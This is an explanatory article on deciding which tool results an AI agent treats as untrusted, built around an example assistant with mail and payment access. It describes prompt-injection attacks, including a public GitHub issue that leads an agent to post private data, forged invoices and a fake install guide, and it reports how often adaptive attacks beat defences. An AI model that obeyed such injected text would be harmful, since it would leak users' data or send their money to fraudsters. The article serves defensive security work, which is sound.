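# Deciding which tool outputs an AI agent should treat as untrusted

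## What tools return to an agent, and why the results carry trust labels

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, reads the results and continues until it has finished a task. A tool is any function the program can run for the model, such as a web search, a mailbox query or a bank transfer, and the data it returns is the tool result. Some results contain text from strangers, and the model may follow instructions in that text. Many designs for securing agents therefore attach a trust label to each tool result. The label records how far the designers trust the result's origin, meaning the people, organisations or programs that could have written the content and the channel it came through. Once the agent has read an untrusted result, the software around the model restricts what the agent may do next.

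The restrictions are fairly easy to write down, but deciding which label each result should carry is harder because one tool can return very different things. For example, a mailbox query may return a manager's note, a newsletter and a fraudster's message in the same format.

The running example is Alice's assistant, which reads the web, her mailbox, a document that her colleague Bob shares with her, and her own folder of files. It can also send mail and make payments.

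### The agent loop

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to pay her plumber's invoice, which is somewhere in her mail. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, describe the standard loop, and for Alice's request it runs like this:

1. The program sends the model the developer's standing instructions, Alice's request and a description of every available tool.
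2. The model replies with a structured request to search the mailbox for the invoice.
3. The program runs the search and appends the result, the plumber's email, to the conversation history.
4. The program sends the model the whole history again. The model now requests a payment, with a payee and an amount that it took from the email.
5. The program makes the payment and appends the confirmation, and the model writes a closing message to Alice.

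The model only produces text. The program running it recognises some of that text as requests for tool calls, which it can execute or refuse. Every rule in this section applies after the request and before the execution.

The problem arises in step 3. Each message in the history has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), and the email's role shows that it came from a tool. But before each query, the program turns the list of messages into a single string. This string is the model's context, all the text it has when it chooses its next step. It contains both Alice's request and the plumber's email, which are both in ordinary language.

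### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone places in content the agent reads, in order to make the agent act for them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of that input as a command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are following. Some people also use the term for users who trick a chatbot directly. Alice has no wish to attack her own assistant, so the only kind that matters here is injection through third-party content, which researchers often call indirect prompt injection.

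Training the model to ignore injected instructions helps, as does putting a detector in front of it, but neither is guaranteed to work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, using deception that would also work on people. A filter that looks for suspicious strings will struggle with a plausible request. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI had already written that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. Some commercial detectors claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate Willison calls a failing grade in web security. Missing even 5 per cent matters because an attacker who can send Alice one email can send her forty.

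A check outside the model is useful because, if the program records that a stranger could have written part of the context, it can block the payment without having to determine whether the stranger's text is an attack.

### Who could have written it, and who may read it

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 post for developers, reduces the method to three steps: label every piece of data, carry the labels over to any data the agent derives from it, and check the labels before each tool call. There are two kinds of labels, and they are easy to confuse.

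A trust label, which the security literature calls an integrity label, concerns who could have written the data, while a confidentiality label concerns who may read it. The two vary independently, so one cannot stand in for the other. Costa and colleagues give a corporate database as an example of a confidential, trusted source and the public web as an example of a public, untrusted one. But a stranger's email in Alice's mailbox is both private, since only she should see it, and untrusted, since anyone could have sent it.

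Merging data also affects possible writers and permitted readers differently. For example, an agent might summarize two documents, one that Ann, Ben and Cem can read and edit, and another that Ben, Cem and Dee can read and edit. Any of the four could have influenced the summary, so the set of possible writers grows to include them all. Only Ben and Cem were allowed to read both documents, so the set of permitted readers shrinks to those two.

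Confidentiality labels limit what an attack can leak, but they would not protect Alice's bank balance, because a payment to a fraudster need not reveal any secret. From here on, we discuss trust labels. In the simplest scheme, data is labeled either trusted or untrusted. Untrusted means roughly that someone outside the set of people trusted for the purpose could have written or altered the data.

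Data derived from several inputs is never labelled as more trusted than the least trusted input. If the assistant summarises Alice's own notes together with a web page, the summary is as untrusted as the web page. The idea goes back to Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which gave every stored object a security class and defined the class of any computed result as the least upper bound, or join, of its inputs' classes. Her examples concerned secrecy. Biba applied the same kind of reasoning to the validity of data in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), and noted that guarding against indirect sabotage requires knowing both the original source of information and the path it took.

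Nobody can yet say precisely which passages in a language model's context influenced a given output. Costa and colleagues therefore cautiously treat the output as derived from all of them, so it takes the combined label of everything in the context. They call this approach sound but possibly too conservative, and mention research that tries to narrow down which passages had an influence.

### The basic policy for consequential actions

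Searching a mailbox changes little, but sending mail or money can do real damage. Costa and colleagues use the term "consequential actions" for tool calls that can do such damage. The basic policy of FIDES, the agent design in their paper, permits a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments (the values passed to it, such as the payee and amount of a payment) are trusted.

In symbols, write T for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for the join. T ⊔ T is T, and any combination that includes a U is U. For a call with label ℓ and arguments with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the policy permits the action only if

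ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T.

The label on the call itself covers the decision to make it. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's email and the model then requests a payment to Alice's landlord, with an amount that Alice typed herself. Even if the payee and amount are correct, the stranger's text could have prompted the model to pay at this moment, so in the simplest version of the design the call is untrusted and the program refuses it.

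The plumber's invoice fails the same test. He is honest and his email contains no attack, but the payment does not go through because the policy depends on who could have written the text, not on what it contains. FIDES can soften this. For example, it can keep untrusted results out of the model's context, then allow a message with an untrusted body as long as the recipient is trusted. A payment would still be a problem if both the payee and the amount came from a stranger's email.

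Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, and the benchmark offered over 900 such pairs by the time of *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each test, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

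On this benchmark, FIDES stopped every attack when its policy checks were on. With the checks off, every design that Costa and colleagues tried, including FIDES, let attacks through. This is strong evidence that the checks stop attacks, but weaker evidence about labelling, because Debenedetti and colleagues had already decided which parts of the simulated world outsiders control. They put attack text only at chosen points where an outsider could realistically have written it, such as the body of an incoming email. If a defence's labels match those choices, it will never encounter an attack in data it has labelled trusted. Costa and colleagues explicitly make a corresponding assumption when they compare designs on example tasks, namely that only data from untrusted sources can contain prompt injections. That assumption is in doubt for a real mailbox or shared folder.

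### A label as a true-or-false statement

FIDES checks each call as the agent makes it. Another approach is to check the whole plan before running any of it, which requires labels that a logical formula can refer to. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind. In CaMeL, one language model turns the user's request into a complete plan, written as a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts values such as an address or a sum.

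CaMeLoT translates the plan into a map of the steps it could take, including both sides of every branch, and tests the map against rules like this one:

`AG(call_send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))`

A stands for "on all paths" and G for "always". The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The formula means that at every step of every path the plan could take, if the step is a call to send money, then neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted. "Tainted" is the usual word in this literature for data with an untrusted label.

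Each name inside the brackets is a statement that is true or false at a given step. `call_send_money` is true at a step that sends money. CaMeLoT gives every variable in the plan one of four origins: the plan itself (for values written directly into it), the user's request, an external tool, or the model that reads untrusted content. A variable computed from others takes the least trusted of their origins. `recipient_tainted` is true if the recipient traces back to an untrusted tool result or to the model that reads untrusted content. For the plumber's invoice, the recipient and the amount both come from an email, so the formula fails, and CaMeLoT sends the plan back for repair along with the path that broke the rule. If Alice types the payee and the amount into her request, neither is tainted and the plan passes.

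The software that tests the formula can prove that a plan obeys it, but not that the origins were assigned correctly, since Nikolaou and colleagues treat the rules for assigning them as part of the configuration. Suppose Alice's plan takes the payee from a file in her own folder. Under the same formula, the payment passes if the configuration counts that folder as trusted and fails otherwise. If the file is an invoice she saved from a stranger's email, the configuration that trusts the folder approves a payment to the stranger.

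Sometimes the origin of a value is unknown when the check takes place. A calendar entry's description might come from Alice or from whoever invited her, and there is no way to tell before the plan runs. CaMeLoT marks all such values as tainted. This is safe, but it leads to what the literature calls over-tainting, which means labeling data as untrusted when no attacker influenced it. Nikolaou and colleagues compared their advance labels with CaMeL's own for the AgentDojo tools that only read data, and the two matched fully for 24 of 46 tools. They matched for 17 of 22 in the travel suite but only 1 of 14 in the workspace suite, which covers mail, calendar and files, the material Alice's assistant mostly works with. The workspace figure is presumably so low because trust in those results often depends on who wrote the particular item.

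### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two widely known rules of thumb use no formulas but still require deciding which tool outputs are untrusted. One is Willison's warning about the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three, as Alice's assistant does, into sending them the private data. Willison advises people who use tools from different makers to avoid combining the three.

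Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person's approval. The last property is broader than Willison's because changing state includes making a payment, which can hurt Alice without leaking anything.

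Meta's Rule of Two is simple to apply once it is clear which inputs are untrustworthy, but Meta's examples leave much of that question open. In one, an email assistant may read private mail and send replies freely, provided that it only processes messages from trustworthy senders, "such as close friends". In another, a coding agent filters its data by "author-lineage", a record of who wrote what, and human reviewers release material that the filter wrongly holds back. Beyond mentioning close friends, the post doesn't explain how to tell whether a sender is trustworthy. If a friend forwards a stranger's message, the sender field shows the friend's name, but the stranger's text also enters the agent's context.

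## What it means for content to be untrusted

Content is untrusted if a principal that Alice does not trust for the purpose at hand could have written or altered it. A principal is any person, organisation or program that can write content. For example, if a friend forwards Alice a stranger's message, the stranger's text is untrusted even though Alice trusts the friend.

"Could have" means that it is enough for an outsider to have had the opportunity to write the text, even if nobody can show that one did. "For the purpose at hand" is needed because trust varies with the action. For example, Alice may trust Bob to tell her the time of a meeting but not to choose the account that receives her rent.

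People often label content wrongly because they misread "untrusted" as meaning that the content is false, that it is malicious, that the tool that returned it is faulty or dishonest, or that the content has no authority to instruct the agent.

### Accurate pages and honest senders

Suppose the assistant finds the fee for renewing Alice's passport on a page by an unknown author, and the fee is correct. The page is still untrusted, because its author could have written a different figure or could change it tomorrow, and the assistant cannot tell from the page alone whether the figure is right.

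A drawback of the label here is that, under the basic policy, the assistant cannot pay a sum that it read on that page. It can still tell Alice the fee, because FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential, but the label does not stop it from repeating a wrong fee to her. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that records where each value in a tool call came from, and it explicitly leaves such cases out of scope because a misleading answer involves no tool call to block.

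Trusted content can also be false. If Bob mistypes a figure in a document that only he and Alice can edit, the document is still labeled trusted. An honest plumber's invoice is labeled untrusted, so the label doesn't imply that the sender is dishonest.

### An honest tool that returns a stranger's text

GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and strangers can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public one. Agents can connect to GitHub through the GitHub MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's functions as tools. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting agents to services like GitHub.

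Microsoft describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to this server. A stranger opens an issue in a public repository, asking for information from a private repository to be posted there as a comment. An agent then handles the issue on behalf of an employee with access to the private repository and posts the private data publicly.

The server returned the issue as the stranger had written it and posted the comment that the agent requested, so an audit of its code would have found nothing to fix. The text of the issue should have been labeled untrusted.

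Microsoft and GitHub have since extended the server to label its results. Files and issues from public repositories are "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories are "private" and "trusted". If the agent's context is both untrusted and private, a policy stops the agent from posting to a public channel. The labels are rather coarse. A maintainer's own issue in a public repository counts as untrusted, while text that an employee copied from the web into a private repository counts as trusted.

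A tool's results are untrusted if the tool is dishonest, since whoever runs it could alter them, but they can also be untrusted when the tool is honest. Sequeira and colleagues assume that the tools' own code is sound and still divide the tools that read data into trusted and untrusted groups. In an email program, they trust the functions that list contacts and drafts, because the program manages that data itself. They treat the functions that read messages and attachments as untrusted, because outsiders write that content.

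### Authority to give instructions

Many developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions from the developer and the user high and those in tool results lowest, whoever wrote them. For example, Alice's own address book is trusted, but the assistant should not follow instructions that appear in it.

Content remains untrusted even when a user tells the agent to act on it, because the user's permission does not change who could have written it. In some AgentDojo tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill it describes. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES blocks many of these banking tasks by design, because reading the file makes the context untrusted.

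Even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would need trust labels. If a forged invoice contains only a payee, an amount and an account number, it has no instructions for the model to ignore, and the model could pay the fraudster while doing exactly what Alice asked.

### The argument for labelling by origin

The case for basing trust labels on origin has three premises and a conclusion:

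1. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
2. An attacker who adapts can evade checks that inspect the content.
3. A program can often establish where content came from without asking a model.
4. The trust label should therefore follow the origin.

The premises are all empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### How often models still follow injected text

Laboratories publish the success rates of prompt injection attacks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has some of the lowest rates. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0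 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the card gives Opus 5 a rate of zero across 129 test scenarios for agents that operate a web browser.

This is progress, but the rates depend heavily on what the testers measured. Some rates are for a model together with its safeguards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, in the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. According to the same article, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only attacks through connectors to outside services, and uses attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

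An attack's success rate also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat also reports February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1 per cent. A low rate for one kind of agent is therefore weak evidence about Alice's assistant, which reads several kinds of content and may receive many messages from the same attacker.

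A model can also score well by recognising theft or sabotage, yet still be poor at telling Alice's instructions from a stranger's. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) separates the two abilities by giving attackers harmless goals. In one of its 100 scenarios, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the injected text asks the agent to log some health readings, which doesn't look criminal but isn't something the user asked for.

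A group of 16 attacking agents could test up to 320 versions of the text in each scenario. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the study, resisted attack in 66 per cent of scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10 per cent. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in 1 per cent. A model's resistance can also fall simply because a better attacker appears. Within 150 attempts, Argon resisted every attack by the Flash models but only 87 per cent of those by another copy of Argon.

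These conditions favoured the attackers. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the attackers could see how the agent responded to each version. A stranger emailing Alice would not see those responses, although he might be able to practise on his own assistant. The attackers' goals were also harmless, whereas a model might refuse to carry out an obvious theft. Still, the results support the premise as worded. Models separate instructions from data much better than they used to, but not reliably enough for an assistant that can make payments.

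### Content checks and attackers who adapt

The main evidence on content checks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their attacks to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

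Four of the 12 were detectors, which read text and flag suspected attacks. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent against the fourth, PIGuard. The automated attacker had access to each detector's confidence score, an assumption that favors the attacker. But people in a public competition had only limited feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would block more ordinary mail.

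Later studies reach similar conclusions, though the numbers vary. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across defences, the success rate of the best attack nearly doubles when the attacker adapts, from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent. The higher figure is still well below the rates in Nasr and colleagues' study, presumably because the models and attacks differ.

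Checking content can still work when the designer can specify exactly what the check should find. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets that the testers had given to a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary code that checked the model's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter probably held because the secrets were known in advance, whereas an attack detector has to recognise attacks in any wording.

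Sequeira and colleagues' defence includes a language model that judges whether a value came from a suspicious passage. They concede that it would not reliably block a fake invoice that looks just like a real one. The two invoices could be identical except for the account number, and nothing in the text would show which number is the fraudster's.

This does not prove that origin labels would withstand a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, but none of them restricts actions according to origin. The closest was Spotlighting, which marks trusted text but relies on the model to respect the marks. Attacks on it succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that lasting defences use properties an attacker cannot easily manipulate, such as provenance. This is plausible, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection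 in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing it with attackers who know the policy and try to fake provenance, and describes the outcome as unknown.

### Establishing origin, and what it leaves out

A program can often determine where a tool result came from by using records that no model writes. For example, GitHub records whether a repository is public, and a mail server can authenticate a sender's address, although sender and author fields are sometimes forged.

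Tracing a single value is harder once a model has handled it. Agent-Sentry asks the agent's model to report where it got each argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these reports can be wrong and that an attacker may influence them. Their software therefore checks whether a value that the model attributes to a trusted source appears there, and searches earlier untrusted results for it. These checks reduce the reliance on the model but don't remove it. FIDES avoids tracing individual values by giving everything the model writes the combined label of its context, but this causes over-tainting. The premise is therefore stronger for whole tool results than for the values a model takes from them.

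An advantage of judging content by its origin is that rewording an attack makes little difference. Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8 to 92.3 per cent of attacks across three phrasings of the injected text. However, all three were fixed templates, so the test is weak evidence of how well Agent-Sentry would stop attackers who adapt to it.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) object in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* that a trust label determines whether data may flow into an action, but not whether the value is correct. If the decisive value comes from an untrusted source, the program can only refuse to act. For example, Alice needs to pay her plumber, but his account number may appear only on his invoice.

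The objection is correct. Origin is a good basis for deciding which values need a further check, but it cannot replace that check. Pandey and colleagues would accept some values when enough independent sources agree. This still requires knowing the origin of each source, because copies of one document should count only once.

### Text that the user pastes into her own request

Suppose Alice pastes advice from a web forum into her request and asks the assistant to follow it. FIDES labels user messages as trusted by default. But a stranger wrote the advice, so under the definition it is untrusted whether Alice pastes it or the assistant fetches the page itself.

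Other designs also trust the user's message. CaMeLoT treats a payee from the user's request as untainted. One of Agent-Sentry's rules treats a tool call as more likely to be legitimate if every sensitive value in it appears word for word in the request. An account number in the pasted paragraphs would pass both tests.

The default is defensible because Alice had a chance to read the text and chose to include it. Comparing one account number with a paper invoice before pasting it is a reasonable check, but skimming three paragraphs checks very little.

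Labelling her whole message as untrusted would be worse, because the label would also cover her own instruction and the basic policy would then refuse every consequential action from the start. Costa and colleagues allow other labels on user messages "if appropriate", but don't develop the case of pasted text. It would be better to split the message, trusting the words Alice typed but not those she pasted. The program could then keep the pasted part out of the planning model's context, as FIDES does with untrusted tool results. The interface would have to record the paste when it happens, because the boundary is lost once both parts are in a single string.

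### One address with two origins

The same value can deserve different labels in different tasks. Sequeira and colleagues give the example of Lily, whose email address appears in a simulated office. In some tasks the user asks the agent to email her. In others the user only wants to delete a calendar event, and injected text tells the agent to send Lily a message the attacker wrote.

Progent, a defence that enforces written rules about tool calls, uses a list of permitted values. If Lily's address is on the list, the attack gets through, and if it is not, the agent cannot do the legitimate tasks. The attack differs from the legitimate tasks in origin, because the address reaches the agent through a tool result, while in the legitimate tasks the user asks for the email.

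The call's origin makes it doubtful, but Agent-Sentry does not block the attack on this ground alone. Its first two stages check the pattern of sources and a list of values from earlier legitimate runs, and they leave the call undecided. A language model then compares the call with the user's request, finds no instruction to email anyone, and blocks it.

On Sequeira and colleagues' benchmark, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4 per cent of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8 per cent of attacks. Progent blocked slightly more attacks, 97.7 per cent, but allowed only 69.2 per cent of legitimate runs. Most requests in this benchmark state at least one sensitive value, such as the payee's account number, whereas requests in AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, leave the agent to find such values in a file or message. When Sequeira and colleagues applied the same trained system to those tasks, it allowed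 only 64.4 per cent of legitimate runs. They attribute the drop partly to these requests, because a value the user wanted the agent to look up has the same kind of origin as one an attacker planted. If Alice asks the assistant to email the organiser of a meeting, and the organiser is Lily, Lily's address comes from a tool result, just as it does in the attack.

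## Web pages, and email and calendar entries from outsiders

Nearly every labelling scheme treats the public web as untrusted by default, because anyone can publish a page that Alice's assistant may come across. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) goes further with a design called PFI, which treats the results of every tool as untrusted until someone changes the label. A tool's developer can mark its results as Trusted, for example when they come from a verified database. The developer can also mark a tool as Transparent if its output derives from its input, and the output then takes the input's label.

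The basic policy stops the assistant from acting on what it reads on untrusted pages, which makes it tempting to exempt sites that Alice already relies on.

### Four possible exceptions

Suppose Alice's employer has a website where only staff can publish. She trusts her colleagues for most of her work, so the assistant can reasonably treat their pages as trusted for that work. This is no longer safe if the site also shows readers' comments or embeds a page from another company. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists embedded third-party content and user reviews alongside malicious sites as places where injections can appear. If the assistant cannot separate the staff's text from the rest, it should treat the whole page as untrusted.

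An allow-list is a list of domains whose pages the agent treats as trusted. A documentation site is a good candidate if the software's maker writes all of the documentation. Trusting the site then adds little risk, because the user already trusts the maker enough to run the software. But some documentation sites let the public edit their pages, and others host thousands of unrelated projects under one domain. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a guide in a fake GitHub repository, and the commands in it install the attacker's software. An allow-list that included GitHub's domain would have labelled this guide as trusted. The attack works without a prompt injection, since the user asked the agent to follow whatever instructions it found.

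An allow-listed shop may write its own prices and delivery terms, but customers write the reviews. When Kim and colleagues adapted AgentDojo's travel tasks, they replaced some that relied on ratings with ones that relied on reviews, because an attacker can manipulate reviews much more easily. A rating is also untrusted if strangers can vote, although a number can't contain instructions.

The assistant can label prices and reviews differently only if the tool returns them as separate fields. In a sample run of FIDES, the tool returns a hotel's rating and reviews together, and the program hides both from the planning model. An isolated model reads them and outputs whether the rating is above 4. The planning model receives only that output.

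A search engine's summary combines text from many pages, so it should be trusted no more than the least trusted page, however reputable the search engine is. PFI's Transparent label would be a mistake here because, although the tool's input is Alice's trusted query, most of the output comes from pages the search engine fetched.

Summaries also make it harder to see which author influenced which sentence. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) found 540 pages on a single host with instructions for models to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to distrust other sources. A model that followed these instructions would write a biased summary, and Alice could not easily notice. She could trust the summary if the engine drew only on pages whose authors she trusts, but a general web search doesn't guarantee that.

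### Hosts and authors

An allow-list of domains can fail for the employer's site, the documentation site and the shop because it identifies only the host that served a page, and several people may have written the text on that page.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by who wrote them. Site operators wrote 80.6 per cent. Another 17.6 per cent came from people who publish through someone else's platform, for example by posting a job advert, and 1.8 per cent came from user interactions such as comments. By these figures, choosing hosts carefully would exclude most injections.

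However, a few hosts with many copies of the same text dominate that count. The study found injections on 285 hosts, and on 106 of them (37 per cent) someone other than the operator had written the injections. This shows that outsiders' text on other people's sites is a common route for injections. It doesn't measure how often allow-lists fail, because these hosts are not a sample of the sites that a careful company would put on one.

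WebMCP, a draft specification on trial in Chrome, lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. For example, a shop could offer a tool that searches its products. In its WebMCP guidance, Google (2026) warns agent developers of "contaminated outputs", in which an otherwise trustworthy site returns malicious instructions within third-party data such as user comments. It recommends restricting the agent to sites relevant to the user's task. This limits where an attack can come from and where stolen data can go, but text from the remaining sites is still untrusted.

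In companion advice for website developers, Google (2026) suggests adding a marker called `untrustedContentHint` to any tool that returns user-generated or externally sourced data. The marker applies to the whole tool, so a shop whose product tool returns both prices and reviews would have to mark both or split the tool in two. A missing marker is weak evidence that the data is safe, since a careless or dishonest site can leave it out. In its sample instruction for agents, Google classifies everything that WebMCP tools return as strictly untrusted, whether or not the tool is marked.

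PFI's users could create a domain allow-list without realising it. When PFI warns a user that the assistant is about to use untrusted data, the user can choose to trust the source once, always or never. PFI stores the choice and applies it to later data with the same recorded attributes, which may include the website's address. If the address is the only attribute that distinguishes the source, choosing "always" for one good article would make PFI trust everything on that site from then on, including its comments.

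### How common injections are on the web

In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections on the public web. The company searched monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages, for phrases typical of these attacks. Most matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to classify them, and people reviewed the results.

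The injections that remained were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance on how to summarise a page, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data or destroy files, and these were generally unsophisticated. The number in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of injections, so its study doesn't show how common they are.

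Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl snapshot (1.2 billion web addresses) and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. Both studies probably undercount, because they searched for known phrases and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Neither was designed to find false information, such as a fake installation guide or account number, that contains no instructions to a model.

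Most of these injections would also fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models complied up to 8 per cent of the time when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure.

These low rates are reassuring about ordinary browsing but a poor reason to relax the default for an assistant that can make payments. A fraudster who wants to reach such assistants will put his text on pages they are likely to read, perhaps pages that appear in searches people make when they have a bill to pay. Alice can't easily check a page by looking at it either, since about 70 per cent of the injections were in parts that a browser does not display.

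### Four rules for email

Anyone who knows Alice's address can put text in her mailbox, and Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites as places where instructions could be hidden. The simplest rule is to treat all mail as untrusted. Alternatively, the program can trust messages from a list of approved addresses, or from anyone at an approved organisation, such as Alice's employer. It can also label the parts of a message separately, trusting a verified sender address or the server's timestamp but not the subject or body.

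The table shows how each rule would label the bodies of four messages. The approved addresses are those of the plumber, Bob and a mailing list that Alice reads, and the only approved organisation is her employer.

| Message | All mail untrusted | By sender address | By organisation | Fields labelled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
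| The plumber's invoice | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| A post to the mailing list | Untrusted | Trusted if the list appears as the sender | Trusted if the employer's domain appears as the sender | Untrusted |
| A stranger's message that Bob forwards | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted |

Treating all mail as untrusted is safe but sometimes prevents useful work. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a password-reset link from her mailbox, and FIDES fails to return the right one because it cannot distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest that the planner could return only links from trusted addresses, perhaps inferring the valid domains from the user's request.

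Approving sender addresses would solve this problem and let the assistant pay the plumber, but it would also let the assistant pay a thief who had broken into the plumber's mailbox and sent an invoice with a different account number. Approving a mailing list's address can mean approving everyone allowed to post to the list.

Approving an organisation saves Alice from maintaining a list of colleagues, but it covers every account there, including those of temporary staff and automated senders. If the organisation has a mailing list that accepts posts from outside, those posts may arrive from its domain too. Both rules misclassify Bob's forwarded message, because he sent it but a stranger wrote most of it. Whether Alice's trust in Bob should extend to what he forwards is a separate question.

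Labelling fields separately gives the body the same label as the first rule does, but keeps some useful information. For example, the assistant can reply to the plumber's verified address to say that his invoice has arrived, without letting the planning model read the invoice.

The header still needs care because the sender chooses much of it. A stranger can use the name of Alice's accountant as his display name, which mail programs show beside the address. If Alice asks the assistant to send her tax return to her accountant and it searches the mailbox by display name, the return may go to the stranger. A verified address is good evidence of where a message came from, but verification doesn't make the address safe to choose as a recipient.

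The fourth rule is the best starting point. A list of approved senders can then let the agent use an email's body in particular ways, such as opening a password-reset link from a company that Alice has an account with, without trusting everything the company writes.

### What sender authentication proves

The rules that depend on the sender are useless if anyone can write Bob's address in the "From" field. Three standards, which mail providers use together, make this harder:

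- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish which servers may send its mail. The receiving server checks the sending server against this list, using a return address that Alice doesn't normally see.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature from a domain. A valid signature shows that the signed parts of the message have not changed since the domain signed them.
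- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the "From" address that Alice sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in that address. The domain's owner can also ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

A DMARC pass is therefore good evidence that the domain in the "From" field authorised the message. It does not prove which person at that domain sent it, so the rule for individual addresses also relies on the provider to stop one customer from sending mail as another. A pass does not show that the account's owner was the one using it, either. A fraudster can register a domain that looks like the plumber's and pass every check, because he controls that domain.

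Authentication also doesn't establish who originally wrote the text. Bob's forwarded message passes because Bob did send it. A genuine message can fail when it goes through a mailing list, because the list's server may not be in the original sender's SPF record, and adding a footer usually breaks the DKIM signature. Many lists avoid this by putting their own address in the "From" field, but a pass then shows only that the message came through the list.

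Costa and colleagues mention DMARC as a possible reason to trust sender addresses. That is reasonable for the address, but it would be a mistake to automatically trust the body too.

### Calendar entries and conditional trust

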